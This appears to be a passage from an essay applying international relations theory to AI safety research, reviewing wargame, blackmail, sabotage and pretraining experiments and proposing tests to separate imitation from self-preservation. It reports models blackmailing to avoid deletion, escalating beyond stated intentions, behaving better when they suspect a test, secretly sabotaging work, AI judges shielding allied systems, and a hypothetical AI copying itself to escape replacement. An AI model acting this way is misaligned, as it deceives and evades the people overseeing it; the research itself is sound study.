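The two leaders could communicate, but this did little to keep the peace. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions roughly matched its announcements 84% of the time, but once a crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had said it would. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust. Institutionalists would not expect promises alone to achieve much, and these leaders had neither inspectors to check a ceasefire nor trade to lose by breaking one.

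Cooperation is more likely in simpler games. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2025 and collected nearly 32,000 decisions. The models' explanations referred to how long the game might last and what the opponent was like, much as Axelrod's theory suggests. Yet Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them, and Claude adapted to the opponent. The prospect of future dealings affects these models to different degrees.

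The evidence on whether models follow rules is mixed. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, models often disobeyed direct orders not to do such things. Among the AI judges, a stricter definition of non-compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 86% to 7%. But in three-quarters of cases the model then gave no valid label, usually because it refused, so it was not much more cooperative. This is still an improvement, because people can see that there is a disagreement when a model refuses.

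Claude misbehaved less when it concluded that it was being tested than when it thought the situation was real. Institutionalists might explain this by the greater chance of detection in a test. But a model also has less to gain from blackmailing someone it thinks is fictional.

Organising AI agents into groups can make them behave less ethically. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent research, describes a comparison in which groups of agents did better on business goals but worse on ethics than single agents of the same model, because responsibility was spread among the group. But the only change that meaningfully improved ethics was choosing a different model.

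### What models learn from stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the constructivist prediction about learned roles. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

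The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions. The bad option always offered something useful for many goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not the other. These are the shares of bad choices before any further training:

| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
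|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to questions the documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. A model picking at random would choose the bad option half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance.

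The models then went through the same further training as assistants. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on text about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary version. The version trained on extra stories of bad AI also behaved better than the ordinary one, which does not fit a simple self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

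This is probably the best evidence for constructivism from the experiments. Changing what the model had read about AI changed its answers, even though the temptations stayed the same. But in Wendt's theory, states learn their roles by dealing with each other, while these models learned theirs from stories before they had dealt with anyone. The test also used small models and single questions with no consequences, so it doesn't show whether a model that says it would accept shutdown would actually do so.

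Larger models offer some support. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on Anthropic's test for agentic misalignment. Anthropic found that it could reduce the rate to zero by training a model on conversations in which the model advised people about ethical dilemmas, even though the test involved using tools rather than giving advice. It also used stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Neither kind of training protected the models from deletion, so fear of anarchy cannot have been the whole cause of the earlier blackmail.

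A score of zero may overstate how well a model behaves, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored zero on the original blackmail scenario, but according to Lynch and colleagues, its rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Part of its good behaviour evidently depended on that recognition rather than on a norm it had fully absorbed in Wendt's sense.

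Training can also make a model's character worse. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations, as if it had learned that it was a bad AI. The documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent this in Tice and colleagues' tests.

It is not clear how deep such a change goes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but much of the effect came from differences in answer length. Once the researchers corrected for this, they could switch the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that standard fixes suppress the problem on the usual test, but that it returns when a prompt resembles the original bad training. Some of these models seem to have acquired a habit tied to certain cues more than a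 lasting identity.

Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that two models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave very differently, and that the rate depends on who judges the answers and what threshold they use. One model might flatter its users while another tries to avoid shutdown, and only the second behaviour would help much in testing realism.

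### Whether models are imitating realists

Language models were trained on Thucydides, Waltz and many novels about computers that rebel. When a model's output resembles the reasoning of a Cold War strategist, the model may be responding to its situation or continuing a kind of text found in its training data.

Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and the wargaming expert Andrew Reddie think that models' imitation of their training data explains much of the escalation. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, to deter their adversaries. Their private doubts are less likely to reach a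 model's training data. Rendall and colleagues cite a similar warning from James Johnson that military AI will inherit the biases of the states that build it.

Payne anticipated the objection, pointing out that his three models behaved very differently in the same Cold War setting and that each kept its style when it changed sides. He adds that models copying the Cold War should have avoided nuclear war, as the superpowers did.

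The first reply shows that the setting did not determine everything, but the setting could still have made all three models more aggressive. The second reply is weaker, because models may be copying what strategists wrote rather than what presidents did, and strategists wrote at length about using weapons that presidents did not use. Herman Kahn, whose ladder of escalation inspired Payne's list of options, was one of these strategists.

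An AI that seizes a power station is dangerous even if it is only imitating thrillers in its training text. But the cause affects the remedy. If models are imitating, better training text should help, and promises of protection may do nothing. If they are responding to insecurity, it could be the other way round.

If models behave as realism predicts because they imitate realist ideas in their training data, then ideas are shaping their behaviour, which is closer to what constructivists say. Realists would need to show that models still compete for power when nothing in their training data suggests it.

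### How an experiment could tell them apart

Suppose an AI keeps copying itself to outside computers when its owner plans to replace it. Researchers could make one change at a time and see which of them reduces the copying:

| Change | If it is imitating | If it fears for its survival | If it is protecting its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train it without war histories or stories of rebellious AI | Less copying | Little change | Little change |
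| Give it a believable guarantee that nobody will delete it | Little change | Less copying | Little change, if people may still alter its goal |
| Let a successor pursue the same goal equally well | Little change | Little change | Less copying |

The causes may also combine. An AI might seek power only if it had both read about doing so and faced deletion, so the researchers would need to test the changes together as well as separately.

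Parts of this experiment already exist. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies the conditions in a scenario separately, and distinguishes models that scheme against their operators without being told to from models that can do so when told how. But another model generates the results of their actions, which may make the scenario less convincing. *AutoHoney* plants opportunities for misconduct in real software projects, which are less likely to look like a test.

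The first row of the table is the hardest to carry out, because removing a subject from the training data means training a new model. Adding documents is easier, since researchers can do it late in the training of an existing model and it works almost as well as including them from the start. Each of Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, and none was capable enough to run a company's email. A filter would also have to catch realist ideas in novels, news reports and chess commentary, and a model that had never read about conflict might be too ignorant to play the game.

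Researchers could run a less expensive test by replacing states and missiles with meaningless names, keeping the payoffs the same and seeing whether the model still arms itself. They would need more than 400 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a fall in misconduct from 10% to 5%. They should also include a peaceful outcome that both sides value, which Payne's game lacked.

### Why stronger systems may behave differently

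Today's models can rarely resist their owners for long, so a model that accepts shutdown may do so because it has no better option. Like Carlsmith's contractor Bob, it might act differently if it could get away with more.

Bad behaviour may not carry over to later models either. Within about a year, Claude models went from blackmailing Kyle in nearly every run of a test to never doing so in the same test, without becoming less capable. Someone who extrapolated from the first result would have been wrong about the later ones, though perhaps not about the underlying risk.

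Experience could matter more in future systems. Most of these experiments last only minutes and use a model that has no history with the people it is dealing with. An AI that remembered years of honest dealings with the same company would have a reputation to protect and some reason to expect fair treatment. It might also remember that the company had deleted its predecessors. Both the institutionalist and the constructivist mechanisms need such a history, so short tests may understate their effects.

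Stronger systems will probably also be better at recognising tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, and it secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12, so suspecting a test did not reliably stop it. A more careful system might hide both its suspicions and its sabotage. As experiments become too large for people to check by hand, researchers will also rely more on AI judges, some of which may change a label to protect a system they agree with.
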